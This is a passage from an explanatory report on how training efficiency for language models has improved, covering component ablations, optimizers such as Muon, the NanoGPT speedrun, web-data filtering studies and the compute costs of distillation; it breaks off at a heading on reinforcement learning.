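The researchers tested whether the gains depend on scale by undoing four changes at once (the activation function, normalization, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule) and training the resulting "retro" transformer at many sizes. Its scaling exponent was 0.089, versus 0.093 for the modern transformer, and they call the gain from the four changes scale-invariant. They also found little difference in slope between SGD and AdamW, although training with SGD was less stable.

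"Scale-invariant" is a reasonable but approximate description. The gap of 0.004 is about a sixth of the gap between transformers and LSTMs, but if it is real, the gain would still double between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP. A slightly worse choice of learning rates for the retro model could produce a gap of that size, so there may be no growth. The experiment also scaled the four changes only together, so a growing gain from one could offset a shrinking gain from another.

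### Why the gains don't multiply

If the four changes worked independently, their gains would multiply to 3.55x, but the measured gain from all four together was only 1.33x. By that measure, moving only the normalization back to its old place did more harm than undoing all four changes.

Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts weren't designed for it. Similarly, an old normalization step may work tolerably with an old positional encoding and activation function, but badly in a network whose other parts were chosen to suit a newer normalization step. Each ablation then measures the mismatch as well as the weakness of the old part, so multiplying the results counts the mismatch several times.

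Adding new parts to an old model can also give a misleading estimate of their benefit. If two changes prevent the same kind of unstable training, either might save a third of the compute on its own, but the second would save little once the first was in place. A part can also help one design and not another. Adam helps transformers, for example, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. A developer therefore can't predict the combined benefit of several published improvements by multiplying their reported gains.

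The size of the shortfall is less certain. The 1.33x comes from lines fitted to many runs, while the gains for single components come from individual training curves. Using individual curves for the combination too gave 2.7x, only a quarter below the predicted 3.55x. The shortfall was larger for the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7x, while the measured gain was 7.9x from the fitted lines and 5.9x from individual curves.

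The measured totals are all below 10x, as is the 3.7x that Patel and Han (2026) attribute to better model recipes.

### Optimizers that work on whole matrices

AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, but most of a transformer's parameters belong to matrices, or grids of numbers. Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, treats each matrix as a unit. It first averages the matrix's recent gradients. That average combines several independent patterns of change, a few of which are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon gives them all about the same strength before taking a step, so the model also learns from the weak patterns. If the averaged gradient is written as P·Σ·Qᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, Muon uses a quick approximation of P·Qᵀ as the update to reduce computation. Soap and Kron, two other optimizers, also use matrix calculations to adjust the gradients.

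Developers of new optimizers have typically claimed that their methods train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) tested ten alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW. The models had 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on one to eight times the amount of data recommended by Chinchilla, using about 2 × 10^18 to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

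For each optimizer, the researchers changed one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the final loss, and repeated the process until no change helped. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and data, then retuned only the settings that mattered for six more. For the largest models, they predicted good settings from the smaller runs. To calculate the speedup, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against its training data and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss.

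No alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Many earlier claims of a 2x speedup seem to come from weak baselines. Several of those studies had used a learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. Comparisons made partway through training were also unreliable, because the ranking of two optimizers could reverse as the learning rate came down.

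The matrix-based optimizers did best, but their speedup fell from as much as 1.4x at 130 million parameters to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion, where Muon no longer improved the average benchmark score. From 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data, which takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP of training. This predicted reversal resembles the hypothetical method Z, whose gain eventually drops below 1.

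The gain also depends on how developers split training compute between model size and data. At a fixed model size, the matrix-based optimizers' speedup grew with the amount of data. The speedup would therefore shrink if a developer spent extra compute on a bigger model, but grow if they trained the same model for longer, as developers do when they overtrain small models to make them cheap to run.

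The speedup is also measured in tokens rather than FLOP. Matrix-based optimizers do more calculation per step, though a good implementation keeps the overhead below 10%. This overhead matters little when the speedup is 1.4x, but it could cancel most of a 1.1x speedup.

A developer with only a few chips may also need a different optimizer. A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues found that two variants of Adam beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to batch size. Semenov's most carefully tuned runs used 20,000 to 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen's runs used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and the two Adam variants average out the noise better than Muon does.

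### Keeping the gain in larger runs

Wen returned to the problem in June 2026 with a different team. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues) traces the problem to weight decay and proposes a replacement called Hyperball.

In a network with normalization, doubling every number in a weight matrix has little effect on the output, because normalization largely cancels the change. If all the numbers in the matrix are pictured as a single arrow, the output depends mostly on the arrow's direction. But the arrow's length determines how far each training step turns it. A sideways step of length 1 turns an arrow of length 10 by about six degrees, and one of length 20 by only about three. Weight decay controls the length indirectly, by shrinking the arrow a little at each step while the updates tend to lengthen it.

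Hyperball sets the arrow's length directly. It scales each update to a chosen fraction of that length, applies the update, and then rescales the arrow to its original length. Developers can use it with Adam, Muon or another optimizer.

On models with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, measured in tokens, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. The lead grew as the training data increased from one to eight times the Chinchilla amount. The best learning rate also changed less with model size, by a factor of about 1.4 compared with 2 to 4 for the ordinary versions. That makes it easier to reuse a learning rate tuned on a small model for a large one.

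These results suggest that the earlier decline came at least partly from weight decay rather than from matrix-based optimizers themselves. There is little evidence beyond 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues report one comparison at 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens (about 8 × 10^21 FLOP), in which Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW. On the transformer curve from the LSTM comparison, lowering the loss that much would take about 1.7 times the compute. This gain is suspiciously large next to 20% to 30%, and the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so AdamW may have been poorly tuned.

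Hyperball seems to help Muon less in small runs. In a public contest that counts the training steps a fixed small model needs to reach a target loss on fixed data, tuned Muon took 3,325 steps both with and without Hyperball. If the difference at 1.2 billion parameters is real, someone who tested Hyperball only in that contest could easily have concluded that it doesn't improve Muon.

A lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee a better model after fine-tuning, the further training on a narrower dataset that usually follows. For *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (November 2026) did nearly 600 training runs with models of 30 million to 600 million parameters, then about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. They measured how well each model learned the new material and how much of the old material it forgot.

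Before fine-tuning, Muon gave lower loss than AdamW at every budget. With enough training data, however, the AdamW models learned more and forgot less during fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned on mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models but at only 10 for the largest. At least on this task, a developer who follows the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter would therefore do better with Muon at 30 million parameters and with AdamW at 600 million. The crossover point varied between fine-tuning datasets, but it came earlier for larger models. A speedup measured by loss can overstate Muon's benefit for developers who plan to fine-tune, and more so for larger models.

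### What effort achieves at a fixed size

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest founded by Muon's inventor Keller Jordan, shows how much people can cut training time without a bigger budget. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model as fast as possible to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The model has about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Training a model of that size on 10 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, and the fastest entries now use far less.

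| Date | Training time | Speedup since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1x |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | 15x |
| March 2026 | 85.6 seconds | 32x |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33x |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | 35x |

A post collected in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) reports the June time and credits the record to Recursive, a group that uses AI to do AI research.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records, which 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. It found that known techniques did most of the work. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7x of the 31x speedup over that period. Adaptations of existing ideas contributed 3.0x, and new inventions 1.6x. (The three factors multiply to about 32x because of rounding.)

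METR also rated how original or difficult each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or switching to a faster library, contributed about 21x. That leaves about 1.5x for the deeper ideas, including Muon. One shallow change, adopting a newly released tool for computing attention, gave a 30% speedup.

The first 20 records, up to January 2025, mostly adopted methods that researchers already knew. Later records have included a larger share of new ideas and have cut training time by another 2.3x, or about 1.8x a year. This later rate is a better guide to the pace of invention at this scale than the 15x speedup of the first eight months.

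In a further analysis from July 2026, METR interviewed two prolific contestants and estimated that each additional 1% reduction in training time takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 of labor. The estimate is very rough, but if it holds, halving the time again would take about 70 such steps and 1,100 hours. The record history mostly omits failed attempts, but *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes dozens of failed experiments behind a saving of 0.6 seconds.

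The speedrun also gives a check on the small-scale results of Gundlach and colleagues. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that compute efficiency in the speedrun improved by 1.61x a year. His team's paper gives a total gain of 155x at 10^18 FLOP between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58x a year. Gundlach himself calls the match suspiciously close.

The agreement is largely a coincidence, because the two figures cover different inventions. The paper's total includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, while the speedrun started with a transformer. The speedrun figure also spreads a gain of roughly 30x over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, although the contest began only in 2024. This is partly reasonable, because the starting code resembled GPT-2 and contestants added inventions from the years in between, but such an average can't show when the gains arose.

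For 2019 to 2023, the years both estimates cover, the paper's predicted gain is 2.85x, while the gain at the speedrun rate would be 6.77x. To explain the gap, Gundlach suggests that some speedrun tricks may not work in larger models, that contestants tuned their methods to the benchmark, and that his paper probably missed some inventions. If the missed inventions account for much of the gap, small developers have gained more from component changes than one would estimate from the ablations.

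### Savings in compute and savings in time

Contestants compete on training time, while the compute-equivalent gain is based on the number of operations. A contestant can save time by using fewer operations or by getting the chips to complete more of them each second. Less precise arithmetic, for example, makes each operation faster without reducing the number of operations.

Gundlach had AI tools estimate the FLOP used for each record and found that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer operations. Better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1x, because the starting code was already highly optimized.

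*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* covers part of 2025 and attributes about 19 seconds of the improvement to ten changes to the model and its training, and about 9 seconds to six engineering changes. Engineering contributed about a third of that improvement. But a run took nearly three minutes at the time, so 9 seconds was only about 5% of the run time, which is compatible with Gundlach's small total.

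Better use of chips probably mattered more before 2024. The largest version of GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the speedrun's starting code, reproduced it in 2024 for $672. Gundlach attributes about 10x of the difference to cheaper hardware and 3x to using fewer operations, which leaves a little over 2x for better use of the chips. These figures are uncertain enough that the gain from better chip use could be close to nothing or fairly large.

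Whitfill estimates that training time on fixed hardware has fallen 707x since the original GPT-2, a much larger gain than the cost reduction of about 75x that Gundlach estimates. METR reports that both find similar savings in operations, around 1.6x to 1.7x a year, or 27x to 41x over seven years. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about other kinds of savings.

Large developers need engineering of this kind just to keep their chips busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that this gets harder as chips get faster and developers split training across more of them. A company may do a great deal of this engineering and still use the same fraction of its chips' capacity as a year earlier. A FLOP-based measure of efficiency would show no progress, even though the company could not have trained its new, larger model without that engineering.

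### Whether the changes work in larger models

A contest with one model size, one dataset and one target rewards tricks that work only in that setting. One engineering change in the 2025 post saved about 1.5 seconds by changing the size of one small group of parameters. Runs with 56 or 72 of these parameters were slower than runs with 64, possibly because of how the chips read memory. Gundlach calls such gains scale-specific, meaning that they appear only near one size rather than growing or shrinking steadily with the budget. Jordan has said that some of the contest's innovations are unlikely to scale.

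Random variation can also look like progress, since two runs of the same code take slightly different times. METR had AI agents try to improve the record, and the apparent gains from two older models disappeared when it repeated the runs. The AI company Prime Intellect published about 10,000 logs from agents working on the speedrun. The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they needed new human records to keep improving. With that many attempts on one small model, some of the winning settings will suit only that model.

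Even so, many of the changes seem to transfer to larger models. Gundlach compared training curves at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and found similar gains, slightly larger for the small model. In a second contest, with 350 million parameters, most of the improvement came in a single step, when contestants used methods from the contest with the smaller model. METR notes that the developers of two much larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon.

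Karpathy has tested the changes at the size of the largest GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying he can now beat that model's score on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100 chips, for about $73. Many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun. His 2024 reproduction cost about nine times as much. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because he used a different test in 2024 and may also have changed the data. But a ninefold saving would be hard to explain if the speedrun's methods worked only at 124 million parameters.

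Finding such improvements pays off far more at large training budgets than at small ones. At Karpathy's price of about $24 an hour for eight chips, a speedrun entry now costs about 50 cents to train. A 1% improvement saves half a cent per run, so it would take nearly half a million runs to recover the $2,400 of labor. On a $100 million training run, the same 1% would save $1 million. Large developers therefore have far more reason to pay for this work, while small ones depend mostly on hobbyists, academics and companies that publish what they find.

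## Filtering and curating training data

The speedrun fixes the training text, so contestants can't save time by choosing better data. Other developers can, and for small models better data has probably saved more compute than all the component changes since GPT-2. The saving from strict filtering seems to shrink as budgets grow, but even the largest runs so far are well below the budget at which it would disappear.

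### From web pages to training text

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers extract the text from each page's code, discard pages that fail simple tests, remove duplicates, and often keep only the pages a classifier rates highly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much text remains after some standard filters.

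| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a language classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many duplicated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Common words | Pages that use words such as "the" or "of" at least twice | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters above and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text without duplicates that also scores well on a quality classifier | 2.1% |

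The first three rows show each filter on its own. The strictest recipe keeps about 21 of every 1,000 tokens in the raw crawl.

To build a quality classifier, a developer collects a small set of text they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or clear answers to questions on Reddit. They train the classifier to tell these examples from ordinary web pages, use it to score the whole crawl, and keep the top few percent. If the classifier worked perfectly, a page x would get the score

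s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding that page among the good examples and in the ordinary crawl. A page can therefore score highly because it is very unlike ordinary web text, even if it isn't typical of the examples.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million parameters on text chosen by such classifiers. Stricter filters generally raised the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, but often made the models worse at predicting the example text. The classifiers seem to help mainly by removing bad pages.

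The size of the gain from filtering depends on how researchers measure it. Training loss can't be used to compare datasets, because simple text is easier to predict whatever its quality. Researchers instead use benchmarks or each model's loss on the same separate text. Even this isn't a complete solution. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's case for tracking progress by loss, names differences in training data as one of the obstacles to comparing models from different developers.

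### Why a small model may gain more

A small model has room for fewer patterns, so it loses more by learning useless ones. Mohri and colleagues prove a simple version of this for a linear model whose data mixes several unrelated tasks. Suppose spam contains a pattern of strength 4 and useful text contains patterns of strength 3 and 2. A model with room for two patterns learns the strongest two and misses one of the useful ones. Filtering out the spam lets it learn both useful patterns. A model with room for three patterns learns them all, so keeping the spam does no harm. The proof illustrates the idea but does not establish it for transformers, which are far more complicated.

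Small runs also need less text. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, one of 10^22 FLOP needs 180 billion, and one of 10^26 FLOP needs 18 trillion. The public DCLM-Baseline dataset has about 3.8 trillion tokens. The two smaller runs could use only a fraction of it without repeating any text, while the largest would have to go through it almost five times or add lower-quality text.

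Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, had already shown that repeated data becomes less useful when training models that match images with captions. They compared training on a full pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on the 10% whose images and captions matched best. When training used 128 million examples in total, counting repeats, the filtered data raised average accuracy by 7.5%. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered pool did better. By then the model had trained on each filtered pair more than 30 times and was learning little from further repeats.

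Training examples lose value when they are repeated, and one formula models this loss by halving an example's value after a fixed number of repeats. The best filter therefore depends on the size of the training budget relative to the amount of good data. In training runs of 32 million examples, keeping the top 10% to 20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. At 640 million, the order was reversed.

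Looser filters can help larger models even when no page is repeated in training, so repetition is not the full explanation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports this finding from more than 500 language models, most of them trained with between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. The study ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks, a method called BETR, and usually kept the top 10%. Over that range of budgets, models trained on BETR-filtered data needed 4.7 times less compute than models trained on unfiltered data to reach the same average score on those benchmarks.

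The best share of the pool to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to 30% at 10^23. The pool had already gone through the simpler filters, so 30% of it is about 4% of the raw crawl, based on the shares in the table above. How strict a filter should be also depends on how a developer scores the pages. When Nait Saada and colleagues used mathematical web pages as the good examples, filtering too strictly lowered ARC-Easy scores, which didn't happen with their other example sets.

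### Seven years of recipes and corpora

In September 2026, Patel and Han published the most direct comparison of better data with better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe and a public text corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include each year's changes to the network, optimizer and training settings. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection built with a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

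Patel and Han trained combinations of recipes and corpora at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they varied model size to find the best split between parameters and training tokens. All the models used the same tokenizer and processed 2,048 tokens at a time. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Yearly rate | Range of yearly rate |
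|---|---|---|---|
| Newer corpus | 12.0x | 1.51x | 1.45x to 1.57x |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x | 1.19x to 1.29x |
| Both together | About 15x | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |

The 15x comes from compounding the joint rate over six years, and is only about a third of the 44x obtained by multiplying the two separate gains. The gap is a little puzzling because Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent. They tested all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP and found that adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add in benchmark points may not multiply in compute, because a point may take more compute to gain at one budget than at another. Each combination also had only one run. A developer who adopted both the new corpus and the new recipe should expect a gain closer to 15x than 44x.

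A rate of 1.57x a year is far below the headline 3x, and Patel and Han give several reasons:

- Some changes may pay off only in larger runs or on longer texts. OLMo-2's extra normalization steps, for example, help to keep large runs stable.
- They left out better tokenizers, synthetic data, text written by experts, and savings in the cost of running a model.
- They scored benchmarks instead of loss, and harder tests of coding or problem solving might reward quite different data.
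- They had to pick one recipe and one corpus for each year, and these weren't necessarily the best available.

Results depend heavily on the choice of corpus and benchmark. The Pile is a public collection of 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and court opinions. Models trained on it did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because such text doesn't help much with the everyday English multiple-choice questions used to test them. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of legal knowledge.

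The scores are also noisy, and Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate, so they expect the true uncertainty about model recipes to exceed their ranges. The GPT-NeoX recipe beat GPT-2 at every budget except the largest, where it fell behind. Patel and Han suspect that benchmark noise explains this reversal, since GPT-NeoX had the lower loss on a separate text.

The experiment stops at 10^19 FLOP, so it's hard to say how the 12x would change at larger budgets. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less to large models, which have more capacity to absorb low-quality text. But OpenWebText is also very small. Its 9 billion tokens are enough to follow the Chinchilla rule without repetition at 10^19 FLOP, but at 10^22 FLOP a developer would have to go through the corpus about 20 times, which would give a newer and larger corpus an extra advantage. The gain from stricter filtering could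 therefore shrink with compute while the gain from having more text grows, and it's unclear which effect would be larger.

### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues separated the effect of filtering from the effect of corpus size by starting every comparison with the same raw crawl. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens, made filtered copies, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often for many passes over the same text. They sought the best result each dataset could give, however much compute that took. Their main measure was the average loss on three separate collections of text.

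On the 670-million-token sample, unfiltered text went from the worst of the six datasets to the best as compute rose. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with it than with text from any of the five filters. The smallest model never did as well with unfiltered text as with text from any of the four looser filters, even after training on 100 billion tokens.

The strictest filter cuts the sample from 670 million tokens to about 14 million. Because that is very little text for a model with a billion parameters, the researchers instead used 100 million tokens that had passed the filter. Unfiltered text still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

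They also deliberately added junk to the crawl. Random strings of letters hurt small models but barely affected large ones. Web pages with the words in random order helped a 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion tokens of training. A scrambled page about Paris still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something from it. False statements would do harm, since a model trained on many statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that. But in a sample of pages on topics such as astronomy and genetics, the researchers found far more that supported the right answer than contradicted it.

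The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the amount of text available. The table gives the approximate point at which a model with a billion parameters did better when trained on the raw sample than on its RefinedWeb version. The compute figures are estimates based on the usual rule of thumb.

| Size of raw sample | Passes through the sample | Tokens of training | Training compute |
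|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10^18 FLOP |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10^19 FLOP |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^20 FLOP |

A sample 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much compute. Larger models needed fewer passes, while a model with 80 million parameters never reached the crossing point on the largest sample.

Mohri and colleagues extended the trend to the full 240 trillion tokens of their crawl in two ways, once with the number of tokens per parameter fixed at 600 and once with the number of passes through the text fixed at four. The crossing was near 10^30 FLOP in both cases. This is some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. They also cite a forecast of 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

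Filtering still helps at current budgets because good text is far less scarce than in the small samples tested. The RefinedWeb filters would leave about 31 trillion tokens of the full crawl. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 41 trillion by the Chinchilla rule, so it would repeat only some of them. Even at 600 tokens per parameter, it would go through the filtered text about seven times. At 10^30 FLOP and the same ratio, it would go through the text more than 300 times, and the model would learn more from the discarded pages. A developer with 10^22 FLOP is a hundred million times below the projected crossing and can safely filter.

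The crossing point is very uncertain, because the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample. The projection also covers only one filter, and a better one could move the crossing. The researchers tested only dense transformers, on a crawl from before 2023, and warn that mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive to bad data. But small developers should still filter unless the projection is wrong by many orders of magnitude.

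A developer can tell from the crossing which dataset is better, but not how much compute filtering saves below that point. The saving could fall steadily, as with the hypothetical method Z, or stay nearly flat until good text starts to run out. BETR's larger models did better with looser filters, which is some evidence that the saving falls gradually, at least for a developer who keeps using the same strict filter.

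### The claim that most progress is data progress

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that researchers credit algorithms with gains that mostly come from data. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training method as Llama 2 but performs much better. He attributes most of the difference to training text closer to the tasks people test, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. He admits he has no detailed evidence, and suggests testing the claim by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

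Patel and Han later ran a similar small-scale experiment and got close to the result he expected. Data accounts for about two thirds of the combined 12.0x and 3.7x gains on a logarithmic scale. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, gives a similar example from larger models. DeepMind's 2021 Gopher family matched two public model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and nothing in Gopher's design obviously explains this. The two later families were both trained on the Pile, which also did poorly in Patel and Han's experiment.

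The claim is weaker for earlier years and for other measures of progress. Patel and Han start in 2019, after the switch to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues start in 2012, measure loss instead of benchmark scores, and attribute most of the gain they reconstruct to that switch. They reconstruct a total gain of 6,930x in the first version of their paper and 3,360x in the revised one. If the 2024 trend estimate of 22,000x is right, better data and everything else they omitted contributed a factor of only about three by the first figure, or six or seven by the second. Their result and Patel and Han's could both be correct, because training on text chosen to resemble test questions can raise test scores a lot without reducing loss on ordinary text much.

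In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho agrees that data probably explains much of the measured progress, but he isn't sure the estimates fit that explanation, because some that tried to exclude synthetic data and models trained on other models' output still found very fast progress. He adds that better data could itself change how steeply performance rises with compute, which would make the effects of data and scale harder to separate.

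Part of the data progress also comes from moving the training text closer to the tests. Millidge compares this to raising a child from birth to pass one exam. In the BETR experiments, with model size and amount of training held fixed, text chosen to match MMLU, the broad knowledge test, gave a score of 53.0 on MMLU and 50.8 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When the text was chosen to match HellaSwag, the scores were 28.7 and 61.5, respectively. The compute saving over no filtering ranged from 1.8x to 10.4x, depending on the test. A model trained on text that matched all ten main benchmarks did worse on 39 others than one trained on DCLM-Baseline text.

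A large gain on a few tests can therefore overstate the drop in compute needed to reach a given level of general ability. But a developer who needs a model for one narrow job does save compute by training it on text that matches the job.

### What free corpora are worth to a small developer

*Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that better data may substitute for compute a developer can't afford. Public corpora make this unusually easy, because a small developer can download the text and benefit without repeating the work of choosing it.

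Scoring the pages can take far more compute than a small budget allows. One of the page scorers in the BETR experiments was a language model with 85 million parameters. At about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, running it over that study's pool of 24 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 400 times the budget of a 10^19 FLOP training run. A much simpler classifier worked slightly better. The compute-equivalent gain doesn't count the compute used for scoring, which is reasonable for someone who downloads the filtered data but overstates the gain for whoever has to produce it.

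In *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), Patel argues that open models catch up quickly because data drives progress and is easier to copy than training tricks. He cites an estimate that they trail the best closed models by only about four months. His explanation may well hold for large companies that are slightly behind, but it applies less to small developers, because many of the open models that catch up have large training budgets. Much of the copying he describes also relies on text generated by the leading models.

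Small developers also lack the data that large companies buy or make for themselves. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labelling companies, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. The money pays experts such as doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers, which don't have to be made public. The 12x gain in Patel and Han's experiment comes entirely from public text, so it is a fair estimate of what a developer with 10^19 FLOP could have gained on those benchmarks without paying for data. But most of the corpora they tested are selections from the same crawl, and there is a limit to how much better selection from a fixed set of pages can help.

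## Distillation and reasoning training

A developer who has used up the best web pages can get more good text from a stronger model. In distillation, a small model (the student) trains on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Studies of pretraining efficiency usually exclude both methods. The evidence is limited, but distillation seems to help developers with small budgets most, while reinforcement learning seems to work better on large models.

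### What the student learns from

In one form of distillation, the student copies the teacher's predictions. Suppose a training text contains the words "she poured the tea into a cup". Ordinary training tells a model only that "cup" came next. A teacher might give "cup" a probability of 60%, "mug" 25% and "pot" 5%, and the student learns from all of these numbers. At each position in the text, the student's training loss is

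−Σ p_teacher(token) · log p_student(token)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. In a simpler form, the teacher writes answers and the developer fine-tunes the student on them like any other text.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested the first form with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of data or compute, beyond which ordinary training does at least as well. This threshold is higher for larger students. The gain from distillation therefore shrinks if a developer keeps training the same small model for longer, but a developer who also makes the student bigger may keep some of it.

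Busbridge and colleagues found that a better teacher improves the student up to a point, after which the student gets worse because it can no longer imitate the teacher well. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A developer with a very small model may therefore gain little from using the strongest teacher available.

### Whose compute counts

Distillation appears to need very little compute partly because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the student model. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and used about 3% of its training compute, a gain of over 30x. But a developer who had to train BERT first would have used about 103% of BERT's training compute in total.

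Running the teacher also takes compute. When a student copies the teacher's predictions, the teacher has to process every token of the training text, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Running a teacher with 7.75 billion parameters takes about 1.4 times as much compute as training a student with 1.82 billion parameters on the same text.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) to estimate the compute used on both the teacher and student sides. R1 is a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek collected about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, mostly worked answers from a version of R1. It then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on these examples for two or three passes. For the 32-billion-parameter student, that comes to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

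R1's own reinforcement learning and data preparation took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, not counting the training of its base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts 100,000 chip-hours at 3.75% of the base model's training, which implies about 2.7 million chip-hours for the base model. The table converts chip-hours to FLOP assuming that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. It also assumes that Alibaba trained the student's base model on at least 20 tokens per parameter.

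| Training run | Developer | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student | DeepSeek | 2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Pretraining the student's base model | Alibaba | At least 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Training R1, including its base model | DeepSeek | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Fine-tuning the student took less than a thousandth of the teacher's compute. A developer who can download both the base model and the teacher's answers benefits from this saving, but only because other companies paid for much larger training runs. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that ordinary training is the better choice when a teacher would have to be trained for only one student.

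The largest developers gain less from distillation because they have no stronger teacher model to copy. If the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers reach that model's capabilities with less compute, but it doesn't give another developer with 10^25 FLOP a more capable model, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. However, Busbridge and colleagues saw some student models outperform their teachers, so this limit isn't absolute.

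DeepSeek's smallest student had 1.5 billion parameters and took about 10^20 FLOP to fine-tune. It solved 28.9% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9%. The larger Qwen students did better on both tests. The students' final scores can't show how the gain from distillation varies with size, because the students started at different levels and the two smallest Qwen students came from models specialized in mathematics.

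### Why reinforcement learning needs some early successes

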